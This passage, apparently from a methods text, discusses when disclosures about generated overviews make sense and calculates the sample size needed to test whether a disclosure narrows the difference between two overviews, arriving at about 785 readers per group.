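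Some of these disclosures seem unnecessary, because a developer who can tell Ruth that cost is missing could add it instead. Disclosure makes most sense where the developer can't avoid making a choice, as with order, or where someone else is checking the answers.

Testing a disclosure takes many more readers than testing an overview. The researcher needs four groups, who read Overview A or Overview B, with or without the disclosure, and the question is whether the gap between A and B shrinks. A comparison of two gaps is less precise than a comparison of two averages, so the number per group doubles:

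$$n = \frac{4\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

In this formula, d is the amount by which the disclosure shrinks the gap. If the overviews differ by 0.4 and the disclosure halves that, d is 0.2, and the experiment needs about 785 readers in each of the four groups, or 3,140 in all. With 63 in each group, the experiment would usually fail to detect the disclosure's effect even if it removed the whole gap.
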